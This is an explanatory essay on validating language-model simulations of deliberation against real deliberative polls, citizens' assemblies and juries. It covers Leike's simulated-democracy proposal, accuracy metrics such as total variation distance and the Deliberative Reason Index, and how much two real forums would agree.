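# Testing simulated deliberators against real deliberative forums

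## What are simulated deliberators, and why compare them with real forums?

A simulated deliberator is a language model that researchers prompt or train to argue and vote as one particular participant in a deliberation would. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue text. Researchers have several simulated deliberators discuss a public question together, and keep the transcript and the votes. Some people want these simulations for a cheap forecast of what a group of citizens would decide. Others want arguments that a real group might overlook, and a few hope that simulations could one day indicate what humanity would conclude after far more thought than anybody has time for.

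Whatever the purpose of a simulation, the obvious check is to compare it with a real forum, in which a group of people deliberate under an organised procedure and their views or recommendations are recorded. Real forums differ considerably in how they work and in the records they produce, and these differences determine what can be compared.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The forums relevant here are mostly mini-publics. Organisers choose a small group by lot to resemble a population, and the group learns about a question and discusses it. One reason to hold mini-publics is that ordinary polls mostly capture surface impressions of headlines, according to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. A single citizen's opinion has almost no effect on policy, so few people spend an evening studying the trade-offs in an energy bill. Social scientists call this rational ignorance,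 and a mini-public temporarily overcomes it for the small number of people who take part.

A deliberative poll surveys people before and after they deliberate. The organisers draw a random sample and question its members on the issues before sending them any information. They then invite the sample to meet, traditionally in one place over a weekend, and send out briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, they assign people at random to small groups with trained moderators. Each group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in front of all the participants. The participants then fill in a final questionnaire. Fishkin and Luskin, two professors who run such polls, also describe a questionnaire on arrival. Where it repeats an item from the first interview, an analyst can separate changes of mind before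 the event from those during it.

The poll produces an average answer to each question, or a share on one side, before and after deliberation, and the difference between the two is the net opinion change. Participants do not have to agree on anything. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a large American poll on climate and energy, held online in 2021 with an automated moderator. The organisers put 72 questions to 962 people, who deliberated in 104 small groups, and to a control group of 661, who only answered the questionnaires. The control group matters because opinions can change over two months for reasons other than the discussion, such as the news. The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions.

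Advocates of the method take these numbers as a picture of what the whole public would think if it could deliberate under similarly good conditions. That picture is hypothetical, since most of the public did not deliberate and may not know that anyone did. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if deliberation changes opinions a lot, many people outside the room will disagree with the result that is supposed to represent their views. A simulated deliberative poll adds another source of error, because it may misrepresent the people in the room, who may themselves be a poor guide to everyone else.

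A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over weeks or months and writes recommendations. Organisers typically send out invitations at random, then select a panel from those who accept so that it matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence at small tables with facilitators, draft proposals, and vote on them. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a chair, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. It recommended replacing the near-total ban in the constitution with a power for parliament to legislate, and voters made that change in a 2018 referendum.

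It is much easier to start checking simulations with deliberative polls than with assemblies, because of what each produces. A deliberative poll produces percentages on fixed questions, and a simulated poll can produce percentages on the same questions. Members of an assembly partly write their own options, so a simulated assembly might produce a sensible recommendation that the real one never considered. Somebody then has to judge how far the two texts agree.

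### How a language model plays a participant

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) clearly illustrates the usual set-up, which begins with the persona, the description of a person that researchers give to the model. A persona can be a few demographic facts, a life story, or the person's earlier answers to a survey. For their main experiments, the researchers took 640 profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, from a collection of invented Koreans modelled on census data. Each profile included a short narrative about the person's life.

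Before any discussion, the model privately chooses between two positions on a policy question, once for each persona. One question was whether to tackle environmental problems with stronger penalties and enforcement, or to rely first on voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. The researchers then fill a "room" with six personas, three from each side, who take turns in random order in each of three rounds. On each turn, the model receives one persona and the full transcript so far and writes one contribution in that persona's voice, which the program adds to the transcript. After every round, the researchers privately ask each persona the question again. They keep these votes out of the transcript, so no persona can simply follow the count.

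One model plays all six people in each of these rooms. The retired farmer differs from the young office worker only in the description at the top of the prompt and the turns that follow from it. The room can therefore represent a public only if the personas bring the opinions that people of that kind actually hold, and if the contributions of the others affect what each agent concludes. Jang and colleagues test these two conditions separately.

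The quality of a simulated discussion is poor evidence of whether its agents were open to persuasion. Two models from other companies graded the discussions for justification, respect, appeals to the common good, and whether speakers responded to each other. Rooms in which no agent changed its vote scored at least as well as rooms in which about half did, on everything except appeals to the common good. The simulation was also much more limited than a real deliberative poll, with three short contributions from each agent and no moderator or experts to question.

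### Leike's proposal for simulated deliberative democracy

Jang and colleagues gave personas to ready-made models. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023) had made the more ambitious suggestion of training a model on recordings of real people deliberating. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, trying to get AI systems to do what people want. Most of his research concerned one system and one person, but some choices apply to every user, such as what a chatbot does by default and what nobody may use it for. AI companies were making those choices largely on their own, and Leike worried that commercial incentives would end up determining them.

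His scheme has four steps:

1. Developers collect value questions, meaning questions on which reasonable people with the same information could still disagree. He would start with awkward chatbot conversations, for instance on politically sensitive subjects or in the grey areas of a content policy, and leave out mathematics and plain matters of fact.
2. They hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions and record everything. AI assistants look up facts and summarise the arguments, so that the people can concentrate on the value judgements. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. Leike thought demographic labels too crude for this, because people who share them often disagree.
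3. They train a language model to imitate each participant's side of the discussion, given that participant's background.
4. For a new question, they run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine the results into one answer.

Leike did not settle how to combine the simulated participants' views, though he thought the choice mattered a great deal. The participants might argue until they reach a compromise, or they might take an ordinary ranked vote. He also considered quadratic voting, in which voters can cast extra votes on the issues they care about most, with each extra vote on an issue using more of their credits than the last. This system gives real people an incentive to trade votes on a black market, but a developer can prevent simulated voters from trading.

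One reason to simulate mini-publics is what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a tension between scale and quality in deliberation: small groups can discuss a question in depth but reach few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people but stay shallow. Leike describes a more extreme version of this problem for AI developers, who may have millions of value questions and may want a provisional answer to a new one within minutes. By his estimate, a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it takes weeks or months. He argued that people could write a chatbot's principles democratically but could not deliberate on every training example to which a developer applies them, whereas a model could. At 2023 prices, he reckoned that one dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated discussion.

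He imagined a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that a user could press to object. This would start a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public sided against ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into training. He offered the scheme as a cheap approximation to human decisions, but wanted people involved in every important one and warned against relying too heavily on simulated democracy when the stakes are high.

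All this depends on the imitation being good, and Leike considered three ways to measure that. The first is validation loss, the model's average error in predicting the words of recordings it did not see in training. He expected little from it, because it mostly rewards matching people's phrasing, while what matters is the general spirit of their values and reasoning. The second is to ask the original participants how well the model represents them, which at least tracks whether they feel represented. The third is to hold a real mini-public on the same question and see whether the simulated one reaches a similar decision. Leike judged this the closest to what we care about, but it is also the most expensive, because each data point requires holding a real mini-public, which the simulation is meant to avoid.

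A further difficulty is that nobody can directly check a simulation in the cases where it offers the most beyond a real forum. He counts it as an advantage that a simulation can include people who were unavailable, or even combinations of traits that no living person has. But he also says that developers must keep checking results against real people, and that this works well only when the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the same discussion.

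In 2023 he also worried that it was technically hard to get simulated participants to change their minds as they learned about a subject. The agents that Jang and colleagues ran in 2026 changed their minds readily, with between 35% and 50% switching sides over three rounds. The open question now is whether they switch when people would, and for similar reasons.

### The link to coherent extrapolated volition

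Leike also presented his scheme as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea about what a very powerful AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) defined it as what humanity would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they converge and agree, and it would extrapolate and interpret them in ways we would endorse. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated wish is for box B.

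Extrapolating what Fred wants requires supplying only one missing fact. Other extrapolations require years of learning and argument, and Yudkowsky allowed that some would end in wishes the present person could not understand. Idealized reflection is the thinking people would do if they had much more time, information and ability. The phrase about growing up together makes deliberation relevant. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate each person as if they made decisions alone in a padded cell, because people form their values partly by dealing with others. A simulation of people talking to each other is therefore a more natural way to model idealized reflection than a simulation of separate individuals answering a survey.

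Even so, the scheme as Leike wrote it is much more limited than Yudkowsky's idea. Full extrapolation would need simulated people whose views develop over time, through intellectual and moral progress that no real person has yet made. Leike wanted to represent the values people have now. When those values change, developers would record new deliberations and retrain the model, and he accepted that moral progress would then be no faster than it is among human beings. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* complains that such a system ties the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025. Retraining answers part of that complaint, if someone keeps doing it. Making the simulated people wiser would answer more of it, but Leike recognized that education and practice in critical thinking tend to change people's values. He listed making simulated people smarter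 without changing their values as an important long-term problem.

### Three uses and the tests they need

A simulated discussion can serve three different purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Suppose the question is how a chatbot should respond when somebody asks about abortion, one of Leike's examples.

A simulation meant to predict a real forum's result should reach a similar one. If 60% of a real mini-public would favour a strictly neutral answer, close to 60% of the simulated participants should too. Researchers can test this by holding the real forum, or finding one whose result the model did not learn in training, and comparing the two. They also have to decide which measures to compare and how close the results need to be. A match on one question is not enough for a developer who wants answers to thousands of questions that no forum will ever discuss.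 That developer needs some reason to expect the simulation to match on those questions too, which is why Jang and colleagues ask whether agents start with the right opinions and whether they respond to each other.

Surfacing arguments is a more modest aim. People read the simulated participants' arguments and do the judging themselves, so it hardly matters if the simulated vote is far off. But the arguments need to include those that real people find important, and the views given to, say, a religious grandmother need to be ones that such women hold. Readers can reject a bad argument, but they can't consider one that is missing, so a proper test would compare the simulated arguments with those from real discussions and look for gaps. Jang and colleagues think this use is more promising, since their agents produced varied reasons on both sides. They could not test it directly because their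 benchmarks recorded opinions, not arguments.

No group of people has ever carried out idealized reflection, so there is no record to compare a simulation against. A real forum is a doubtful substitute. If people would move away from the forum's conclusion after another year of study, a simulation that reproduces that conclusion exactly has got the idealized answer wrong. A simulation that disagrees with the forum might be closer to the idealized answer, or it might just be a poor model of the participants, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Philosophers also dispute whether idealized conclusions should have any authority over us. Evidence for this use of simulated deliberators has to be indirect. For example, one could check whether they change their views as real people do when those people get more time and better information, over whatever period real people can manage.

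## What has to match before a simulation counts as accurate?

Researchers can compare a simulated forum with a real one on the participants' starting views, the net opinion change, each person's change, the spread of views, the arguments, the quality of the discussion, and the final vote or recommendation. The simulation's purpose determines which of these need to match. Several can match by accident, so how researchers measure them matters.

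### Starting views

The simplest measure is the mean absolute gap, which is the average size of the difference between the simulated and real shares on one side of each question. Jang and colleagues used it to compare their simulated Koreans with two national surveys. Without a persona, the model's default answers differed from the public's by an average of 41 percentage points. Adding each person's sex, age, education and region to the prompt cut the gap to 30 points, and adding a life story did not reduce it further.

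Simulated personas can come close to the public's overall views while misrepresenting the views of particular groups. The personas came closest to the public on whether to tackle environmental problems with stronger penalties, which 43% of them and 54% of real respondents preferred. But only 32% of personas aged 60 and over chose penalties, the lowest share of any age group, while real people of that age were slightly more likely to favour them than people in their twenties. Jang and colleagues therefore also counted how often the personas correctly showed which of two groups was more favourable. The personas were right in 49 of 110 comparisons, about as often as expected from guessing.

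For questions with more than two answers, researchers can use total variation distance. It adds up the differences between the real and simulated shares for every answer, ignoring signs, and halves the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |real share − simulated share|

If a real forum splits 60/30/10 across three options and a simulated one splits 40/40/20, the distance is 20 points. In other words, a fifth of the simulated participants would have to change their answers for the two to match. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turn this distance into a score by comparing it with the distance of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

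score = 100 × (1 − simulation's distance ÷ uniform guess's distance)

The uniform guess is about 27 points from the real forum in this example, so the simulation scores 25 out of 100. Ten of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested on ordinary survey and behavioural questions scored below zero, meaning the uniform guess was closer. Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers, so on a scale from 0 to 10 it penalises mistaking a 0 for a 1 as much as mistaking it for a 10. It therefore makes sense to compare the averages too.

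### Net opinion change

Suppose support for a proposal in a real forum rises from 50% to 60%. Simulator A starts at 70% and falls to 60%, while simulator B starts at 40% and rises to 50%.

| | Before | After | Net change | Gap at start | Error in change | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real forum | 50% | 60% | +10 | | | |
| Simulator A | 70% | 60% | −10 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Simulator B | 40% | 50% | +10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

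A simulation's error in the final share equals its error in the starting share plus its error in the change. Simulation A matches the final share only because two 20-point errors cancel out, and it gets the direction of change wrong. Simulation B matches the change exactly but ends 10 points too low because it started 10 points too low.

A came closer to this forum's result, but B looks more promising for forums that have not happened yet, because its error is easier to correct. Organisers could survey the real participants beforehand and add the simulated change to their answers. With B this gives the correct 60%, but with A it gives 40%, which puts the majority on the wrong side. The correction assumes that the change would be the same from a different starting point, which may well be false. In Jang and colleagues' simulations, rooms ended close together on six of seven questions, whether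 they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly divided.

A forecast that nobody changes their mind is also a useful baseline for any simulator. Here that forecast would be 50%, exactly as far from the result as B's. In a forum where opinion barely moves, it would be almost exactly right, so a simulator's small error in the final result is impressive only if it is smaller than the baseline's.

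With many questions, researchers can correlate real and simulated net changes. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made a similar comparison in *DeliberationBench*, using real people who talked to chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models. Across 65 proposals, the average changes correlated positively with those in four earlier deliberative polls. A control group that talked to the chatbots about travel showed no such pattern. The study tested how chatbots influence people, but the same comparison would work for simulated deliberators. Random error in both sets of changes weakens the correlation, so the measured value probably understates the true relationship.

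Simulated changes in opinion can correlate highly with real ones and still have large errors. If opinion rose by 2, 4 and 6 points on three questions in a real forum, and the simulated changes were −4, −2 and 0, the correlation would be 1 even though the simulator never got the direction right. The average error in the changes and the share of questions with the right direction would reveal the problem.

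### Who changes their mind

Net change also leaves out how many people moved. If a forum of 100 people starts out split 50–50, and 20 people on each side switch to the other, the split is still 50–50. A simulation in which nobody moves would match the starting share, the final share and the net change, but miss all 40 switches.

One remedy is a table that records how many people moved from each answer to each other answer. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, compare such tables for real online discussions among groups of four and for simulations of the same groups. They build each agent from one participant's demographics, first opinion and reasons, so they can also compare individuals. Their update error is the average absolute difference between each participant's real change in opinion and the simulated change. If the right number of agents made each switch but they were the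 wrong agents, the tables would match but the update error would be large.

Chuang and colleagues measure the spread of views with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the group's average, and compare how much it changes in the real and simulated groups. On a yes-or-no question, the share on each side determines the standard deviation, so the comparison adds information only when people answer on a scale. Hewitt and colleagues' results show why the spread is worth checking as well as the average. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but on a scale of 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations and fell by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not clearly larger than in the control group, but there was no sign of the convergence seen in the polls.

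Two groups can have the same averages and the same spread before and after, and still have changed in different ways. In one, everybody might move a little towards the middle. In the other, some sceptics might become supporters and some supporters sceptics. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, use three measures to separate these possibilities:

- **Variance change** is the percentage change in the variance of people's answers, which is the square of the standard deviation. A negative number means that views converged.
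- **Stance softening** is the correlation between people's first answers and their changes, with the sign reversed. It is positive when people with high answers tend to come down and people with low answers tend to go up.
- **Opinion mixing** uses Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of participants. Count the pairs whose order stayed the same, subtract those whose order reversed, and divide by the number of pairs. If nobody overtakes anybody, τ is 1, and lower values mean more mixing.

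They applied these measures to two online deliberative polls held with Meta, one on virtual worlds in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. About 7,900 people deliberated, and a control group of about 7,200 only answered the two surveys. Deliberation increased mixing on nearly every question, with τ lower for the deliberators than for the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. On the median question in 2022, τ was 0.248 for the deliberators and 0.296 for the control group, so about 62% of pairs kept their order with deliberation and 65% without it.

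The effect on variance depended on the question. In 2022 the control group's answers converged for 69 questions, while the deliberators' answers converged for 43 and spread out for 28. Softening was only slightly greater among the deliberators than in the control group (0.59 against 0.58 in 2022, and 0.56 against 0.53 in 2023).

Without the control groups, these numbers would be very misleading. People often answer the same question differently the second time, and someone who gave an extreme answer can hardly move except towards the middle. If both answers were random, softening would be about 0.71, which is higher than in any of the real groups. Most of the reordering also happened without deliberation. A simulation therefore needs its own controls, and it should match the difference that deliberation makes. One control is to ask the agents again without discussion, which changed 16% of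 answers when Jang and colleagues tried it. Another is the sealed monologue, in which each agent sees only its own earlier turns.

None of the three measures covers people who form an opinion for the first time, because Goyal and colleagues had to leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. Among the 2022 deliberators, the share of such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3%.

### The arguments and the quality of the talk

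There is no standard measure of whether a simulation raises the right arguments. Jang and colleagues counted the distinct reasons each agent gave for either side and found that the number nearly doubled over the discussion. But a count does not show whether real participants would give those reasons. Researchers could look for gaps by listing the reasons in a real forum's transcripts and calculating what share the simulation also produced. If it produced 15 out of 20, they should read the missing five, since those might all come from the same kind of participant.

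Political scientists have better-established measures of how well people discuss. The Discourse Quality Index, developed for parliamentary debates, covers how speakers justify their positions, whether they show respect, and how they engage with opposing views. In *Appendix: Discourse Quality Index*, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) tell coders to score each speech act separately in seven categories. The AI judges in Jang and colleagues' study applied three of the index's indicators, scoring justification from 0 to 3, and respect and appeals to the common good from 0 to 2. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have not established what score counts as high or low quality. A simulation's scores are therefore mainly informative when compared with those of real people, ideally discussing the same question.

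Coding transcripts by hand is slow, so some researchers use AQuA, an automated measure. It predicts 20 features of each comment and adds them up, weighting each by how much ordinary readers value it (*Supporting Online Discussions*, 2024). AQuA supplies one of the two scores in DelibSim, a benchmark for simulated deliberation introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026). The other score is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures whether a group shares an understanding of how reasons relate to policies.

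Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains how the DRI works. Each participant rates a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about the topic, and ranks several policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. The index then uses the average gap between the two correlations:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average |correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings|

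If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings correlate at 0.5, the gap is 0.3. A group in which every pair had that gap would score 0.4, and a perfectly consistent group would score 1. A group can score highly even if its members disagree about what to do, as long as their disagreements about policy reflect their disagreements about the considerations.

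DelibSim comprised 1,980 runs with groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice without a discussion. The simulated discussions scored 2.94 on AQuA and human ones scored 2.98, but the human transcripts came from Europolis, a separate deliberative poll, so the people and the agents discussed different questions. On the DRI, members of the real assemblies gained about 0.10. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained only about 0.03 more than agents that had no discussion, and the effect varied so much between topics that it might be zero.

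The agents' survey answers also began much closer together than the real members' did, with an average distance of 6.5 between two agents and 18.8 between two people. This is not very surprising, because the main experiments gave the agents no personas. In a pilot with personas based on clusters of real answers, the distance rose to 27.7, far above the human figure. This is probably partly because each group contained one agent from each of five clusters, whatever the cluster's size. On one topic, one cluster contained only one of the 29 people, yet it supplied a fifth of the simulated group. The DRI did not improve in the pilot.

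Neither score depends on what the participants decide, so a simulated assembly could match a real one on both and still recommend the opposite policy. Jang and colleagues also found that agents can discuss a question well without changing their minds. Goyal and colleagues studied how talk and opinion change are linked in real forums, using 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberative poll at American colleges. Opinion moved further towards a proposal in groups where people spoke in its favour, even among members who stayed silent on it. The relationship was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference. These are correlations, so they may not reflect persuasion. Simulations can still be tested on whether they reproduce this pattern, which is harder to match by accident than a final percentage.

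### Four proposed checks

Some deliberation scholars want to use simulations to support real forums, and have suggested four kinds of validation:

| Issue | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Representation of participants | Compare the simulated perspectives with public debate and with interviews of varied people, looking for gaps and stereotypes |
| Group dynamics | Compare shifts in simulated groups with those in deliberation experiments, such as a fall in polarization when members hear diverse views |
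| Individual dynamics | Compare individuals' changes with research findings, such as the link between gaining knowledge and changing one's opinion |
| Quality of judgments | Examine whether the reasoning uses good information and connects to participants' values, and whether factual judgments stay the same when irrelevant details change |

The first check is the most useful for surfacing arguments, and researchers can do it without holding a forum. The second and third are weaker when they rely on general findings. For example, a simulation that always reduced polarization would look realistic if judged by the example in the table, but it would have been wrong about the 28 questions on which the 2022 deliberators' views spread out. Comparing the simulation with real results on the same question avoids this problem.

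The fourth check is whether the simulated participants reason well, which is different from reasoning as real participants do. Agents that notice evidence real people overlook may do well on this check but predict the forum less accurately.

### Votes and written recommendations

When participants vote on fixed options, researchers can compare the vote shares and check whether the same side won. A simulated 49% and a real 51% are two points apart but lead to opposite decisions, whereas 60% and 90% lead to the same decision.

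The written recommendations of a citizens' assembly are harder to compare, and automatic measures of text similarity are a poor guide. Chuang and colleagues use two such measures for discussion posts, one based on meaning and one on shared sequences of words. But two recommendations can use nearly the same words and propose different things. Suppose a simulation of Ireland's assembly had proposed deleting the constitutional ban on abortion without giving parliament a power to legislate in its place. The text would look very similar to the real recommendation, but the resulting constitution would be different.

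A more reliable method would be to split both documents into separate proposals and have several judges match them without knowing which document is which. Researchers could then report the share of real proposals with a simulated counterpart and the share of simulated proposals with a real one. Both figures are necessary because a simulation that produced hundreds of proposals would match most of the real ones by chance. The judges would also have to decide whether a carbon tax with rebates is the same proposal as a carbon tax, and they would often disagree. Goyal and colleagues' four human raters all agreed on only 15 of 40 statements when labelling them as supportive, neutral or opposed, which is a much simpler task.

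Researchers could avoid some of these judgments by giving the simulated participants the real assembly's final proposals and comparing the percentage of each group that votes for them. But this wouldn't test whether the simulation would have come up with the proposals. Researchers could also ask the assembly's members to vote on the simulated recommendations. If most members approved a proposal they had never considered, it would be a useful contribution to their discussion, but the simulation would still have failed to predict what they wrote.

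## How closely would two real forums agree with each other?

If organisers held the same forum twice with new participants, the two results would differ somewhat, and no simulation could match both, however well it models people. The noise ceiling is the best agreement a perfect simulator could show despite this variation. Without an estimate of it, nobody can tell whether a 4-point error comes from a fault in the simulation or is about as small as any forecast's error could be.

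Two real forums may disagree for several reasons. A new lottery picks different people, and they are assigned to different discussion groups, where somebody may tell a persuasive story that nobody tells in the other groups. The experts, moderators, briefing materials, location and news may also change. Analysts can estimate the effects of who is picked and how they are grouped from a single forum, but they need repeated forums to measure the other effects.

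### Sampling error

Suppose 59% of a forum's 471 participants end up on one side, which is close to the result of the Korean nuclear poll in the next section. If they are a simple random sample, the standard error of that share is:

√(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 471) ≈ 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 55% to 63%. Discussion in groups widens it, because people who talk to each other influence each other, and their final answers are no longer independent. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by:

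1 + (group size − 1) × within-group correlation

With groups of ten and an illustrative within-group correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45 and the standard error rises to about 2.7 points, as if the forum had only 325 independent participants. If group members converged more strongly and the correlation was 0.2, the standard error would be 3.8 points.

A perfect simulator would give the average result of endless repeats of the forum. If each forum's result has a standard error of 2.7 points, the simulator would still miss any one forum by 2.2 points on average. Two real forums would differ by 3.1 points on average, and by more than 7.5 points about one time in 20.

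A single close match is therefore weak evidence. The perfect simulator would come within 1 point of the forum only about 29% of the time, while a simulator that was always 3 points too high would do so about 16% of the time. Estimating the share to within 1 point at 95% confidence would take about 9,300 people, even without grouping. That is more people than deliberated in the two Meta polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed.

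Net opinion change has a sampling error that depends on how many people switch. If 15% of the 471 participants switch towards a proposal and 5% switch away from it, support rises by 10 points with a standard error of 2 points, before any correction for grouping. That is precise enough to show that opinion rose. But if the true change were only 2 points, with the same standard error, about one forum in six would show a change in the wrong direction, so even a perfect simulator would be marked wrong on direction for about a sixth of such questions.

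### How noise lowers a correlation

Noise also limits the correlation between real and simulated changes across many questions. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the real changes × reliability of the simulated changes)

Reliability here means the correlation we would expect between two repeats of the same measurement. If the changes in two real forums would correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the real changes is 0.8. Averaging many runs can make the simulated changes almost perfectly reliable, so a perfect simulator's changes would correlate with the real ones at √0.8, or about 0.89. If researchers ran the same simulator only once, and the reliability of a single run was 0.7, the correlation would be about 0.75.

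A good simulator can therefore predict a forum better than a second forum would. The second forum has its own sampling error, so it would correlate with the first at only 0.8, while the averaged simulation could reach 0.89. Researchers still need to know how closely repeated forums agree to work out that 0.89 limit.

Reliability also depends on how much the true changes vary across questions. Suppose each measured change has a standard error of 2 points. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability is 25 ÷ (25 + 4), or 0.86. If their standard deviation is only 2 points, reliability is 0.5 and the highest possible correlation is about 0.71. A simulator may therefore score worse on one poll than on another simply because opinions in the first poll moved by similar amounts on every question.

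### The Texas utility polls

Organizers rarely repeat a forum with the same questions, briefing and population but a fresh sample. The closest example to a large series of repeats is the eight deliberative polls that electric utilities serving Texas held between 1996 and 1998. State regulators required the utilities to consider customers' preferences when planning how to meet demand, and each utility ran its own poll with roughly 170 to 230 participants.

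Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, treated the series as a test of whether results depend on incidental details, such as a charismatic expert. The polls shared a basic design but varied in many of these details. Of the 231 experts who answered participants' questions, 141 appeared at only one poll and none appeared at all eight. The first poll lasted a full weekend, and the later ones were shorter.

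The first three polls, in Corpus Christi, Abilene and Shreveport, used very similar questionnaires. Luskin and colleagues combined the policy questions into 11 indices. The table shows how the average on each index changed, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Index | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building fossil fuel plants | +18 | +9 | +6 |
| Importing power | +7 | +25 | +15 |
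| Competition between utilities | −5 | −8 | −20 |
| Promoting economic growth | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Jobs and the local tax base | −3 | −3 | −8 |
| Reducing need through efficiency | +14 | +11 | +15 |
| Limiting environmental harm | +6 | +3 | +4 |
| Meeting everyone's basic needs | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Keeping costs low | +1 | −7 | −7 |
| Using a mix of resources | not asked | +13 | +17 |
| Using renewables | −5 | −3 | −7 |

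On eight of the ten indices that all three polls covered, opinion moved in the same direction each time, and the changes on the other two were small. Luskin and colleagues also found no question on which opinion rose significantly in one poll and fell significantly in another.

The sizes of the changes were much less consistent. Support for importing power rose by 7 points in Corpus Christi and 25 in Abilene, a gap too large to explain by which customers happened to attend. The correlations between the changes, calculated from the published figures, are about 0.66 for Corpus Christi and Abilene, 0.80 for Corpus Christi and Shreveport, and 0.89 for Abilene and Shreveport. Their average is 0.78, which would put the ceiling for a perfect simulator at roughly 0.88. This is a very rough estimate from 10 or 11 indices. Each index averages several questions, so results for single questions would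 be noisier.

The average index moved by about 8 points, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about that much. The average gap between two polls' changes was about 5 points, so predicting one poll's changes by copying another's would have cut that error by less than half. A simulator with a 5-point error would be about as accurate as a real poll held a few hundred miles away.

Some of the gap between the polls reflects real differences between their populations, which a good simulator should predict. The correlations may therefore make the ceiling look too low. They might also make it look too high, because some of the agreement comes from features that the three polls shared, such as similar briefing materials. Researchers could separate these effects only by repeating the polls and varying one thing at a time.

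The other five polls are harder to compare because each had its own advisory committee and its own questions. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that all eight produced the same basic pattern. Before deliberation, more than half of the participants wanted their utility to pursue renewable energy first. Afterwards, this share fell in many of the polls, and the share who put energy efficiency first rose in every one. From watching the discussions, Lehr and colleagues concluded that participants had realised that renewables could not yet meet all of a utility's needs. Several of the people who reported these results helped design or run the polls, so an independent analysis would be useful.

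Opinion on deregulation was much less stable. In the first three polls, which took place before deregulation was a serious issue in Texas politics, participants became less supportive of competition between utilities, although the briefings and experts hardly mentioned it. The later polls covered deregulation directly, and support for it rose in some places and fell in others, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. A simulator that reproduced the early results perfectly would have predicted the later ones poorly.

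With hindsight, Lehr and colleagues thought that fewer polls might have produced the same basic results, but none of the utilities was convinced that findings from another area applied to its own customers. A utility that doubts a real poll from another area has at least as much reason to doubt a simulated one.

### Parallel juries

In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) report on three citizens' juries they ran in Scotland over the same period. A citizens' jury is a mini-public, typically with 12 to 25 members, that hears from witnesses and then works towards a joint view. All three juries followed a standard format and considered what principles should guide decisions about wind farms, but one area already had a wind farm, another had one planned, and the third had neither.

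Jurors answered questionnaires at the start and after each of three phases: information, reflection and deliberation. The information phase influenced opinions most in all three juries, but the size and direction of the changes depended on who was on the jury, and the outcomes varied with the local context. Because there was only one jury in each kind of area, the effect of living near a wind farm is hard to separate from the effect of the particular people who took part.

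Two small juries can vote differently by chance even when everything else is the same. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two five-day juries of 18 people each, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, which followed an identical process so that researchers could compare their results. If both populations were evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, the difference between two such juries in the share voting yes would have a standard error of nearly 17 percentage points. One jury could vote 11–7 in favour and the other 11–7 against without suggesting any real difference between the cities.

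Discussion itself might also make results erratic, for example if everyone follows whoever speaks first. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by bringing the same people back together to judge a similar case. They changed the pseudonyms participants saw so that members would not realise they had already deliberated with each other. The experiment involved 1,403 people and 259 online trials, according to the legal website JD Supra. Juries were as consistent as individuals.

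That is encouraging, because a simulator is unlikely to predict a result that depends on who speaks first. But the experiment kept each jury's membership fixed, and the members only exchanged text messages. It therefore leaves out the variation that comes from drawing new participants, and perhaps some that arises when people spend a whole weekend together.

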